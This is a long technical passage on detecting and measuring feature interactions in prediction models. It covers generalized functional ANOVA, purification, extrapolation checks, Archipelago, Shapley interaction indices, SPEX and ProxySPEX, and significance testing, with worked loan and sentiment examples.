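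König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, work out the same example for normally distributed inputs with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. They define the pure interaction as what remains after subtracting the best additive approximation, where "best" means the smallest average squared error on the real distribution. For x₁x₂, that approximation is

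ρ/(1 + ρ²) × (x₁² + x₂²) plus a constant.

From their formula for the remainder, the interaction's share of the variance of x₁x₂ is ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))²:

| Correlation | Share of the variance that is interaction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% |

The function is x₁x₂ in every row. As the correlation rises, curves in x₁ and x₂ alone can reproduce more of it.

Correlation can also hide an interaction when you compare how well the inputs predict the output alone and together. König and colleagues show this with the function x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂, where the inputs have a correlation of 0.5. Each input alone explains half of the output's variance, as it would for x₁ + x₂ with independent inputs, yet about 26% of the variance is pure interaction. The interaction makes the pair more informative than the two inputs separately, but the correlation makes part of their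 information redundant, and here the two effects cancel.

### Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA

The basic functional ANOVA fails on correlated inputs because it can produce an interaction term for a function that has no interaction. Take f = x₁ + x₂, with normal inputs as above and a correlation of 0.9. Fixing x₁ and averaging f over the records that share its value gives x₁ + 0.9x₁, because x₂ averages 0.9x₁ in those records. The recursion therefore sets the main effects to 1.9x₁ and 1.9x₂. Their sum exceeds f by 0.9(x₁ + x₂), so the recursion adds an interaction term of −0.9(x₁ + x₂), whose variance is 81% of the total.

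Hooker's solution, in *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables* (2007), was to define all the components together through a weighted least-squares problem. As Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, restate it, the components are the functions g_u that minimize

∫ (f(x) − Σ g_u(x_u))² p(x) dx,

where the sum runs over every set of inputs u and p is the joint density of the inputs. Errors therefore count in proportion to how often the inputs occur, and errors at impossible inputs don't count.

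Minimizing the error does not settle the split by itself, since one could put the whole function into its largest component and have no error. So each component must also satisfy a condition called hierarchical orthogonality:

∫ f_u(x_u) g_v(x_v) p(x) dx = 0 for every strict subset v of u and every function g_v.

An interaction component must not contain anything that functions of fewer of its inputs could express. A component for a pair of inputs, for example, must be uncorrelated with every function of either input alone. Equivalently, it must average to zero when one input is held fixed and the other varies as it does in the data.

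Unlike in the basic version, two main effects may be correlated. For x₁ + x₂, the components are x₁ and x₂, and the interaction is zero at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. With only two inputs, the pair component is the function minus its best additive approximation, so it agrees with König and colleagues' pure interaction.

To test whether two groups of inputs that together cover all the inputs interact, König and colleagues fit a sum of two functions, one for each group, and treat the remainder as the interaction. Fitting this sum to the model's outputs on real records takes one query per record and requires no extrapolation. However, any part of a group's separate effect that the fitted functions miss will look like interaction.

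Hooker's cost of exclusion also still makes sense when p is the real distribution, if it is defined as the smallest squared error of any sum of functions that each leave out one input in u. This error can't rise as u grows, because any sum allowed for the smaller set is allowed for the larger one. A search can therefore still prune, but the four-query estimator no longer gives this error, so each candidate needs its own fit.

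### When the components are unique

If two inputs are always equal, the output x₁ could be a main effect of either input or half of each, and no data can decide. A unique answer therefore requires some limit on the correlation. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2012), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, proved that the components exist and are unique if there is a constant M above 0 such that

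p(x) ≥ M × p(x_u) × p(x without u)

for every way of dividing the inputs into two groups. The right-hand side, apart from M, is how common the combination would be if the groups were independent. The condition thus requires every combination a tester could create by swapping groups of values to occur in reality at a reasonable rate. Pregnant men violate it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Correlated normal inputs violate it in the far corners of their distribution, but König and colleagues still obtain a unique answer for x₁x₂. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves uniqueness under two milder assumptions. No group of inputs may exactly determine another, and the remaining dependence, expressed through a matrix of maximal partial correlations, must not be too strong.

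Chastaing and colleagues also adapted the variance shares, because the variances of correlated components don't generally add up to the total. Their index for a component is its variance plus its covariances with the other components, divided by the variance of the output. The indices sum to 1, but some can be negative. For 2x₁ + x₂, where each input has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9, the total variance is 4 + 1 − 3.6 = 1.4. The index is (4 − 1.8)/1.4 = 157% for x₁ and (1 − 1.8)/1.4 = −57% for x₂. A negative index means that the input's effect mostly offsets effects of the others, not that the input is useless.

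### What it costs to compute

The definition requires solving for all the components at once, and it needs the joint density of all the inputs, which is hard to estimate when there are many. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016), which introduced accumulated local effects (ALE), raises both objections and adds that treating the inputs as independent simplifies the calculation but brings back the extrapolation. *functionalANOVA* (2019), the documentation of an R program based on Hooker's paper, describes a compromise that estimates the input distribution from data and uses it to weight a grid of query points. However, a grid with ten values for each of six inputs already has a million points.

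Limiting the decomposition to main effects and pairs still leaves 210 components with 20 inputs and 125,250 with 500. *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) therefore looks for methods that assume most components are zero.

Ferrere and colleagues found an explicit set of building blocks for the components, which turns the problem into an ordinary regression. They start with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that each average to zero over the interval from −1 to 1. For a set of inputs u, a building block is

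(product of one such polynomial for each input in u) / p_u(x_u),

up to a constant, where p_u is the joint density of the inputs in u. To see why this satisfies Hooker's condition, multiply a block by any function of a strict subset of u and average over the data. The average brings in a factor of p_u, which cancels the denominator. What remains is a plain integral, and it equals zero because at least one polynomial involves an input that the other function lacks.

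The tester then queries the model once for each real record and finds the coefficients by least squares. With 20 inputs, interactions up to pairs and polynomials up to degree 5, there are 1 + 100 + 4,750 = 4,851 coefficients. Ferrere and colleagues tried this on six real datasets with between 8 and 81 inputs. Main effects alone, or main effects and pairs, accounted for between 85% and 100% of the variance of the trained models' outputs. The rest may come from higher-order interactions or from errors in the fit.

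The proof assumes continuous inputs in a box where the density is never close to zero, so it doesn't cover inputs with impossible combinations of values. Where combinations are possible but rare, dividing by a small and uncertain density can make the coefficients unstable. Ferrere and colleagues describe their estimator as a proof of concept and leave the effect of density errors to later work.

### Purification

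The same question arises for models that already consist of main effects and interactions. The loan table with the interaction of 4 can be written as 10, plus 3 for a home, plus 4 for a guarantor, plus 4 for having both. It can also be written as 21, minus 7 for lacking a home, minus 8 for lacking a guarantor, plus 4 for lacking both. The outputs are identical, but the main effect of a home is 3 points in the first version and 7 in the second.

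Lengerich and colleagues call the process of restoring a unique form purification. For a pair of inputs, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each cell of the interaction table a weight, such as its share of the records.
2. Subtract each row's weighted average from the row, and add it to the main effect of that row's value.
3. Do the same for the columns.
4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero, then move the average of each main effect into the constant.

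None of these steps changes any output. For interactions among three or more inputs, the algorithm starts with the largest and works down, moving whatever it removes from a three-way table into the pairs and then into the main effects. The result is Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA for the chosen weights.

In the loan table, start from the version that adds 4 for having both. With equal weights, the row for homeowners has an average of 2, which moves into the main effect of a home. The columns then average −1 and 1, which move into the main effect of a guarantor. The remaining entries are +1 and −1, as before, and the algorithm stops after one pass. Now suppose that 60% of applicants have neither, 20% have both and 10% fall in each of the other cells, a correlation of 0.52. The algorithm ends with a different interaction:

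| | Score | Interaction, equal shares | Share of applicants, correlated | Interaction, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | +1 | 60% | +0.25 |
| Guarantor only | 14 | −1 | 10% | −1.5 |
| Home only | 13 | −1 | 10% | −1.5 |
| Both | 21 | +1 | 20% | +0.75 |

A home is now worth 4.75 points instead of 5, and a guarantor 5.75 instead of 6. The variance of the interaction falls from 1 to 0.6, and its share of the total variance falls from 6.2% to 3.3%. The mixed difference is 4 under both distributions.

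For any table of two yes/no inputs, the purified entries are inversely proportional to the cells' shares, with alternating signs, because only then do the weighted entries in each row and column cancel. It follows that the interaction variance is

(mixed difference)² / (1/w₁ + 1/w₂ + 1/w₃ + 1/w₄),

where the w's are the four shares. One rare cell is enough to make this small. If 49% of applicants have neither, 49% have both and 1% fall in each remaining cell, the variance drops to 0.08. The best additive score is then wrong by only 0.04 points for 98% of applicants, but by almost 2 points for the other 2%. If a cell is completely empty, the interaction on the data is zero whatever the function would return there.

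In simulations, Lengerich and colleagues found that the first pass removes nearly all the error. But strong correlation slows the algorithm. In a two-by-two table, each pass multiplies the remaining error by the square of the correlation. Each pass therefore leaves 27% of the error in the table above, but 92% when 98% of applicants have both or neither.

The algorithm needs a function made of flat steps, such as a set of decision trees. For other functions, Lengerich and colleagues suggest first fitting an approximation of that kind. They also had to choose weights for cells with few or no records, and compared equal weights, each cell's share of the records, and a mixture of the two.

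Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models with interactions to imitate COMPAS, a reoffending-risk score used in bail decisions in the United States. The strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weights. In a model of California house prices, the interaction of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until purification removed this artifact.

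Purification also changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment on whether random forests learn interactions. The experiment used five data-generating formulas, with labels such as "redundant" and "synergistic". After purification, the four formulas with an interaction all had the same interaction strength, and differed in their main effects or in the interaction's sign. The forests' apparent trouble with some kinds of interaction was therefore partly due to weaker main effects.

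Because the weights come from a population, two populations can give different main effects for the same model. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) is about the errors this can cause, and discusses both the functional ANOVA and ALE. A tester who compares two groups of applicants should use one set of weights for both, or compare mixed differences, which don't depend on weights.

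### Whether to query off the data

Someone who wants to know what the function does has good reason to query it anywhere, because a nonzero mixed difference from a deterministic function proves an interaction even at unrealistic inputs. Querying only realistic inputs can hide even a simple dependence. Suppose f = x₁ and both inputs have a standard deviation of 1. If the tester redraws x₁ without regard to x₂, half the average squared change in f is 1. If the tester instead redraws x₁ from its distribution given x₂, the result is 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. As Borgonovo and colleagues note, the unrestricted version is zero only if the function does not depend on the input.

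Methods that measure only what an input adds to the others have the same weakness with proxies, inputs so correlated with another that a model can use either. Liu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* that removing one input and retraining gives correlated inputs low scores. Rare combinations of inputs can also become common. If a lender starts advertising guaranteed loans to renters, applicants with a guarantor and no home may go from 1% of the total to 20%.

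The argument for testing only realistic combinations of inputs is that users never give the model any others. An interaction that appears only for impossible inputs, such as pregnant men, affects nobody and may be an accident of how the trees split. Retraining could remove it without changing any prediction that matters. The argument is stronger when the aim is to learn about the world through the model. König and colleagues avoid mixing values across records for this reason, and Hooker and Mentch recommend redrawing an input conditionally on the others, retraining without it, or fitting a simpler substitute model.

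Borgonovo and colleagues describe a way to redraw an input conditional on the others. They convert each column to a normal distribution by rank, predict the input from the other columns, and shuffle the prediction errors between records. They then add the shuffled errors to the predictions and convert the result back to the original scale. The new records follow the real distribution if the converted columns are jointly normal. In their example with a correlation of 0.95, the new points stayed within the cloud of real ones, whereas shuffling the errors without the conversion put some points outside the possible range. They also use ALE's design, which moves an input only to the ends of a narrow interval around its recorded value.

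Redrawing each input separately in this way isn't enough for a mixed difference, because the fourth query contains both new values, and each was drawn to fit the other input's old value. The tester has to check all four points, or draw the two new values together and then check the two mixed points.

I would not treat either kind of query as a replacement for the other.

A tester can run the four-query estimator, split the draws by whether all four points resemble real records, and report the two groups separately. A large interaction in the realistic group affects actual cases. An interaction that appears only in the other group is still a property of the function, and it matters if the input distribution might change.

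### Signs of extrapolation

The simplest way to catch unrealistic queries is to check them against rules that no real record breaks, such as a minimum age for retirement. To catch less obvious cases, the tester can put the inputs on a common scale and measure the distance from each query to the nearest real record. If that distance is greater than 99% of the distances between real records and their own nearest neighbors, the query probably involves extrapolation.

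The tester can also detect unusual queries with a separate model, a classifier trained to distinguish the test's queries from real records. If the classifier does no better than chance on new examples, it provides no evidence that the queries are unusual. If it is nearly always right, most of the queries were unlike the real records. In 2013, Munson compared two detectors that used information from inside the prediction model with two separate models. The separate models were more reliable, though Munson recommends combining both kinds. A tester who can only query the prediction model is limited to the separate kind. In *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022) describe a similar safeguard they built into the statistics program JMP to steer users away from extrapolated predictions.

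If the mixed difference stays near zero while the steps are small and jumps once two of the corners leave the data, the interaction may come from extrapolation, although a real threshold can produce the same pattern. Predictions from tree-based models often go flat beyond the last records. Neural networks tend to be erratic there. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, the networks' curves varied more from one training run to the next when the inputs were correlated. A tester who has the training data, or similar data, can fit several models of about equal accuracy and compute the same mixed difference in each. If the models give similar predictions on real records but different mixed differences, the data did not determine the interaction.

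## Interactions within a single prediction

Most of the scores so far describe a function across many inputs. An applicant whose loan a model turned down, or someone checking a model's answer to a question, wants to know about a single input. The usual approach is to treat each part of that input, such as a word, an image region or a field of a record, as something the tester can keep or remove.

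### Four queries on one input

To test two parts, query the model with both kept, with the first removed, with the second removed, and with both removed. The interaction is

f(both kept) − f(first removed) − f(second removed) + f(both removed),

which is the mixed difference with "kept" and "removed" as the two values.

A model rarely accepts a true gap, so removing a part means replacing it with something else. Take the sentence "The service was not bad" and test "not" and "bad". The sentiment scores below are invented, with positive numbers for praise:

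| Replacements | Both kept | "not" replaced | "bad" replaced | Both replaced | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank for each word | 2 | −6 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| "really" for "not", "good" for "bad" | 2 | −7 | −5 | 8 | 22 |
| A blank for "not", "terrible" for "bad" | 2 | −6 | 1 | −8 | −1 |

When blanks replace the missing words, "not" raises the score by 8 if "bad" is present and lowers it by 1 if "bad" is missing, so the interaction is 9. In the last row, the interaction is close to zero because "not" softens "terrible" about as much as it softens "bad". All three results are correct, but for different questions. A tester should choose the replacement that fits the question, and try a second one to see how much the result depends on the choice.

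Published methods differ in how they replace the removed parts of an input. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), replace each removed word with an underscore and turn removed image regions black. Kang, Butler and colleagues, in *SPEX* (2025), replace removed words with the marker that a language model reads as an unknown word, and blur removed image regions. A black patch can look like an object, and a sentence full of blanks is unlike most text, so these replacements raise the same extrapolation problem as correlated inputs.

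To test for interactions in a single record, the tester can take replacement values from other records. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) runs the four queries with 100 or 200 background records and averages the results. Positive and negative values can cancel in that average, so Oh also reports the average absolute size when testing one field against all the others together. In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had a large effect on its own, and its interaction with the rest of the record changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. In Oh's test with correlated inputs, drawing replacements only from similar records made the ranking of interacting pairs less accurate.

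The tester also has to decide what counts as a single part of the input. Some language models split "lousy" into two fragments, and an interaction between the fragments may reflect only the word's spelling. Interactions between whole words, or between whole sentences in a long document, are usually easier to interpret.

### Archipelago

Archipelago, the method of Tsang and colleagues, tests each pair in two contexts, because a pair may interact in one context and not in another. The first context keeps all the other parts of the input, and the second removes them all. The pair's score is the average of the two squared mixed differences.

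The pairs share most of their queries. For p parts, the method queries the full input, the empty input, and every version with one or two parts removed or with only one or two kept. This takes p² + p + 2 queries, or 422 for 20 parts and about 250,000 for 500.

Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into groups. If parts 1 and 2 interact, and so do parts 2 and 3, all three go into one group. This finds larger interactions without testing for them, because a larger interaction requires all its pairs to interact. It can also group three parts that have no three-way interaction, as in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. A threshold on the pair scores keeps the groups from growing too large, and Tsang and colleagues used only the top three pairs for their text examples.

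Each group receives a second score, the output with only that group kept minus the output with everything removed. This is the group's total effect and can differ in sign from its interaction. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the second insult lowers the output less than the first, so two insults have a positive interaction, which could be misread as praise, even though together they lower the output.

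Testing in both contexts can still miss an interaction. Suppose a model responds only when three particular words are present and three others are absent. If the sentence contains all six words, every pair scores zero in both contexts. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures of real and blank parts don't produce large interactions. To support this, they found that the top pairs changed little when they added a third, random context.

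The first test of Archipelago used four functions of 40 inputs with known interactions. Archipelago ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting one. On three of the functions, which contained AND conditions on up to 20 inputs, no other method had more than a 78% chance of ranking an interacting pair above a non-interacting one, and most were close to 50%. Those functions suited Archipelago's choice of contexts. When a condition involves 20 inputs, a random context gives the 18 inputs outside the tested pair the required values only once in 262,144 tries on average, so methods that sample contexts at random almost never try one that reveals the interaction.

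The other tests compared the group scores with human labels. They used BERT, a language model, on film-review sentences and ResNet152, an image classifier, on photographs. The figures cover the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores:

| Test | Archipelago | Best other method | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, correlation with human ratings | 0.745 | 0.670 | 0.657 |
| Phrases, correlation with human ratings | 0.836 | 0.794 | 0.286 |
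| Image regions, chance of ranking a relevant region first | 0.919 | 0.786 | 0.626 |

These results show that people would find the scores sensible. They are weaker evidence that the scores describe the model correctly, because a model can reach the right answer for reasons that no human annotator would mark.

### Three Shapley-based indices

Archipelago checks two of the many possible contexts, while Shapley-based indices combine all of them using rules from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. If v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are kept, then v(T) equals a baseline plus the sum of the joint effects m(S), called Möbius coefficients, over every nonempty set S inside T. For a single part, m is the change in output from adding it to an empty input. For a pair, m is the mixed difference with all other parts removed.

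The Shapley interaction index averages the mixed difference over contexts, giving each size of context the same total weight. In terms of joint effects, Kang and colleagues give it as

I(S) = Σ m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), summing over every set T that contains S.

The Shapley-Taylor index first fixes a largest size ℓ. A set smaller than ℓ simply gets m(S). A set of size ℓ gets

I(S) = Σ m(T) / C(|T|, ℓ), summing over every set T that contains S,

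where C(|T|, ℓ) is the number of sets of size ℓ inside T. Each larger effect is thus split equally among the sets of size ℓ that it contains.

Faith-Shap also fixes ℓ, but it chooses the scores that best reproduce the model's outputs. It uses weighted least squares to fit a sum of effects, one for each set of up to ℓ inputs, to the outputs for all subsets. Subsets that keep almost all or almost none of the inputs get the most weight, and the fit must be exact when all inputs are kept and when none are.

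Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if it sees three particular sentences, so v is 1 with all three and 0 otherwise. The only joint effect is m = 1 for the triple. With scores for single sentences and pairs only, the indices are:

| Index | Each sentence | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
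| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Faith-Shap values are easy to check. If each sentence has score a and each pair has score b, fitting the full input exactly requires 3a + 3b = 1. The fitted output is a with one sentence and 2a + b = a + 1/3 with two, while the true output is 0 in both cases. The squared error is smallest at a = −1/6, which makes b = 1/2.

No pair of sentences has any effect without the third, yet all three indices give the pairs a positive score. A pair score can therefore come entirely from a larger interaction. The negative Faith-Shap score only corrects for the pair scores. It doesn't mean that a sentence hurts the answer, since adding a sentence never lowers v.

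Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty input, so a reader can treat them as shares of the prediction. Shapley interaction scores don't add up this way, and each one makes sense only as an average over contexts. Faith-Shap is designed to give the best predictions of the output when some sentences are missing. In the example, its squared error over the six partial inputs is 1/6, half that of Shapley-Taylor.

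Different indices can lead to different conclusions about whether a pair interacts. Let v = x₁x₂(1 − 2x₃), where xᵢ is 1 if part i is kept and 0 if it is removed. The mixed difference of parts 1 and 2 is +1 without part 3 and −1 with it. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both give the pair 0, because the opposite effects cancel, as they do in partial dependence. Shapley-Taylor gives it 1/3. Archipelago squares the differences, so they don't cancel, and its score for the pair is 1.

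### What a negative score can mean

A negative interaction has at least two explanations. The parts may substitute for each other, so that either is enough, or one part may switch the other off. Oh shows that the score can't tell these apart. Take two inputs uniform between 0 and 1, where removing an input means averaging over its possible values. In the first case, the model returns 1 if either input is above 0.5, and both are. In the second, it returns 1 only if both are above 0.5, and only the first one is:

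| | Both kept | Only input 1 kept | Only input 2 kept | Neither kept | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Switching off (AND) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In both cases, input 1 adds 0.25 on its own and nothing when input 2 is kept. Input 2 alone raises the output by 0.25 in the OR case, replacing what input 1 would have contributed, but lowers it by 0.25 in the AND case.

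Oh tested this on random forests, XGBoost and neural networks. A rule that used only the first input's own Shapley score and the pair's interaction score never identified either mechanism correctly. Adding the effect of the remaining inputs raised accuracy to 74% for substitution and 76% for switching off. The same extra information worked about as well with Shapley scores, so the problem is reporting the interaction as one number. For a single pair, the tester can fix this without extra work by reporting the four outputs, which are already available, next to the score.

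### Inputs with hundreds of parts

A 500-word review has 124,750 pairs of words and more than 20 million triples. Sparse Fourier methods assume that a few interactions account for most of the output, so they don't have to test each combination separately.

The Fourier transform writes v as a sum of terms, one for each set S of parts. Each term has a fixed size, and its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the parts in S are present. The coefficient F(S) is the average of v over all subsets of parts, with those signs applied to the values of v. For a pair, 4F(S) is the mixed difference averaged over every context with equal weight. If the tester keeps or removes each part by a fair coin toss, these terms are the functional ANOVA components of the masked output, and the term for each nonempty S has variance F(S)².

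SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, recovers the large coefficients as follows:

1. Combine eight random masks in all 256 possible ways, and query the model with each result. A mask is a list of which parts to keep. Transforming the 256 outputs sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and gives the total of each bin.
2. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them. To identify its set, flip a chosen group of parts in every mask and query again. The bin's total changes sign if the flipped group includes an odd number of the set's parts.
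3. Repeat with other groups, and read the set from the pattern of signs. The groups come from an error-correcting code, so the method can tolerate some wrong signs.
4. Subtract each coefficient found from the other bins that contain it. Some bins that held two large coefficients now hold one, so the search can continue.

Kang and colleagues run this with three independent sets of masks. For inputs of 467 to 973 parts, they use 50 flips plus the original masks, for a total of 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 queries. Fifty flips are enough because the sets are small. There are about 7 trillion ways to choose five parts out of 973, and 50 yes/no answers can distinguish about 1,000 trillion possibilities. For inputs of up to 14 parts, querying every subset takes fewer queries.

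They measured faithfulness, the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the recovered terms explain on 10,000 new random masks. The film reviews went to DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier. The questions about passages (DROP) and about several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) went to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The last column shows the best method that scores parts only one at a time:

| Input | Queries, thousands | SPEX | Single parts only |
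|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 22–28 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 35–39 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 43 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 31–35 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 35–39 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28–31 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX needed about 82 terms on average for the longest reviews. Its advantage is small on shorter inputs. Fitting all pairs directly scored 0.90 on reviews of 32 to 63 words, and did slightly better than SPEX on HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences. But a direct fit for 1,000 words would have about half a million pair terms.

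In one case study, GPT-4o mini was given a modified version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The test relied on the probabilities of "true" and "false", which not every service returns.

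### ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP

Tens of thousands of queries are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by also assuming that when a set of inputs has a large interaction, smaller sets within it do too. In a sentiment task and an image-caption task, they took the sets with the largest interactions and removed one input at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among those with the largest interactions.

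Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one part at a time. ProxySPEX queries the model with random masks, trains boosted trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. It then keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough in those two tasks. For an input with n parts, the number of queries is a multiple of n log₂ n. Butler and colleagues tried multiples from 2 to 8, which gives 4,096 to 16,384 queries for a 256-word input.

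ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the queries on the sentiment and image-caption tasks, but was only about three times faster on DistilBERT and five times faster on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Across the datasets for these two tasks plus DROP and HotpotQA, with inputs of 60 to 512 parts, ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a method that doesn't model interactions. The Llama models used for DROP and HotpotQA have 8 billion parameters according to the paper's main text but 3 billion according to its appendix.

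*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, ProxySHAP. It also trains trees on masked outputs, but calculates Shapley interactions directly from the trees, which is much faster when the trees are deep. It can then estimate the interactions in whatever the trees failed to predict and add those to the result. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ. It also explained CLIP better on inputs of about 60 to 72 parts, with between 1,000 and 100,000 queries.

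The correction for the trees' errors doesn't always help, because it is noisy. Thies and colleagues recommend it for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of queries is far above n^(k−1), where n is the number of parts and k is the largest number of parts in an interaction. For triples among 100 parts, that means far more than 10,000 queries. On CLIP, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

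### When the sparsity assumption fails

There is evidence that interactions in language models are often sparse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that only a small fraction were large and most were close to zero. But this sparsity was observed in the models and inputs tested and may not hold for others. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail without it. If all 4,950 pairs among 100 words interact about equally, each of the 256 bins contains about 19 large coefficients, and the signs no longer identify any one of them. SPEX may then find nothing or return the wrong sets.

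ProxySPEX can also do poorly on sparse functions whose large interactions contain no smaller ones. Butler and colleagues built such a function from ten random sets of five parts, and the boosted trees did poorly on it. A tree chooses one part at a time, and here no single part improves the prediction until the other four are in place.

Low faithfulness on new masks reveals both problems, though it doesn't show which interactions are missing. An explanation with high faithfulness can still miss an important interaction, because a random mask removes about half the input. Suppose the output is 1 if a certain word is present, plus another 1 if 20 other words are all present. A random mask keeps all 20 about one time in a million. An explanation that mentions only the first word would have a faithfulness of 0.999996, yet it would miss half the output for the full input. Archipelago finds this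 interaction because removing any of the 20 words from the full input lowers the output by 1.

The same example shows that sparsity depends on how one writes the function. An AND of 20 words is a single term in the Möbius form but more than a million equally small terms in the Fourier form. An OR takes many terms in the Möbius form, and even two words need three, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a method that splits each output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the total size of the interactions. The exact version requires evaluating every subset, so it suits inputs with few parts. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier form for long inputs because small errors in the outputs stay small, whereas the Möbius form can magnify them.

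Even a sparse explanation can need more queries than the tester can make. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat each noisy query as supplying a limited amount of information. If the explanation contains more information than all the queries can supply, no method can recover it reliably. Their experiments concern single important parts, but the theorem covers any finite list of candidate explanations. Choosing five important words out of 100 takes about 26 bits, while choosing five interacting pairs takes about 54. Dividing an image into smaller regions raises the requirement in the same way. They also found a range of query counts in which recovery was possible in principle but the standard regression methods failed.

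The recovered interactions can also be hard to understand. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) finds a "persistent semantic gap" in SPEX, because complicated logical relations among words don't correspond to anything researchers already know about the task. It therefore makes sense to treat the interactions as candidates and test the important ones directly on the original input. For the four words in the trolley problem, this test takes 16 queries with the rest of the text unchanged, plus 16 for each alternative set of replacement words.

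## Testing whether a measured interaction is real

Calling an interaction real can mean that the function contains it, that the same learning method would produce it again from new data, or that it exists in the process that generated the data. An interaction can be real in one sense and not in another, and each claim needs a different test.

### Three questions about the same interaction

Suppose the true loan scores are additive: 10 with neither a home nor a guarantor, 14 with only a guarantor, 13 with only a home and 17 with both. Sixty percent of applicants have a guarantor, and half of each group own a home. A lender trains a decision tree with three leaves. The tree splits on the guarantor first, because it has the larger effect. It then splits on the home only among applicants with a guarantor, because they are the larger group. Everyone without a guarantor gets that group's average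 score, 11.5. The tree's mixed difference is 17 − 14 − 11.5 + 11.5 = 3.

The tree contains an interaction that the true scores lack, and a tree trained on another large sample of applicants would contain the same one. Gao and Sun use a similar tree to show that retraining can reproduce an error. A model can also learn an interaction from chance patterns in its training sample, and that interaction can disappear when the model is retrained on new data.

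| Question | What can mislead the tester | What the test usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does this function contain the interaction? | Too few contexts, random outputs | Queries |
| Would a retrained model learn it again? | Chance patterns in one training sample | The learning method and enough data to train more models |
| Does it exist in the data's source? | Errors that the learning method repeats, correlated inputs, noise in the outcomes | Recorded outcomes and new models |

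An outsider who can only query the model can answer the question about the function. The other two questions usually require training data or the ability to refit the model, which outsiders often lack.

### Sampling error within one function

For a deterministic function, one mixed difference larger than the rounding error proves that the two inputs interact. The tester needs statistics when the outputs vary at random or when the goal is an average over many contexts.

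The test planned earlier for the loan model uses 500 applicants as contexts. Suppose the mixed difference in approval probability averages 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across applicants. The standard error is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.012 to 0.048. The average interaction is therefore above zero, but it may be below 0.02, the smallest interaction that matters in that plan. With 5,000 applicants and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.024 to 0.036.

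More contexts reduce only this kind of error. Even a million queries to one model can't show whether another training run would give the same interaction.

Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, describe a test that needs no refitting. It compares the model f with a restricted version g, which adds up the partial dependence on each tested input and the partial dependence on all the other inputs together. If the tested inputs have no interactions, f and g have the same variance. The difference can be written as

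Var(f) − Var(g) = Cov(f + g, f − g),

so the tester can calculate one product for each record, average the products, divide by the standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. When the inputs are independent, the difference in variance is the total variance of all interactions that involve the tested inputs.

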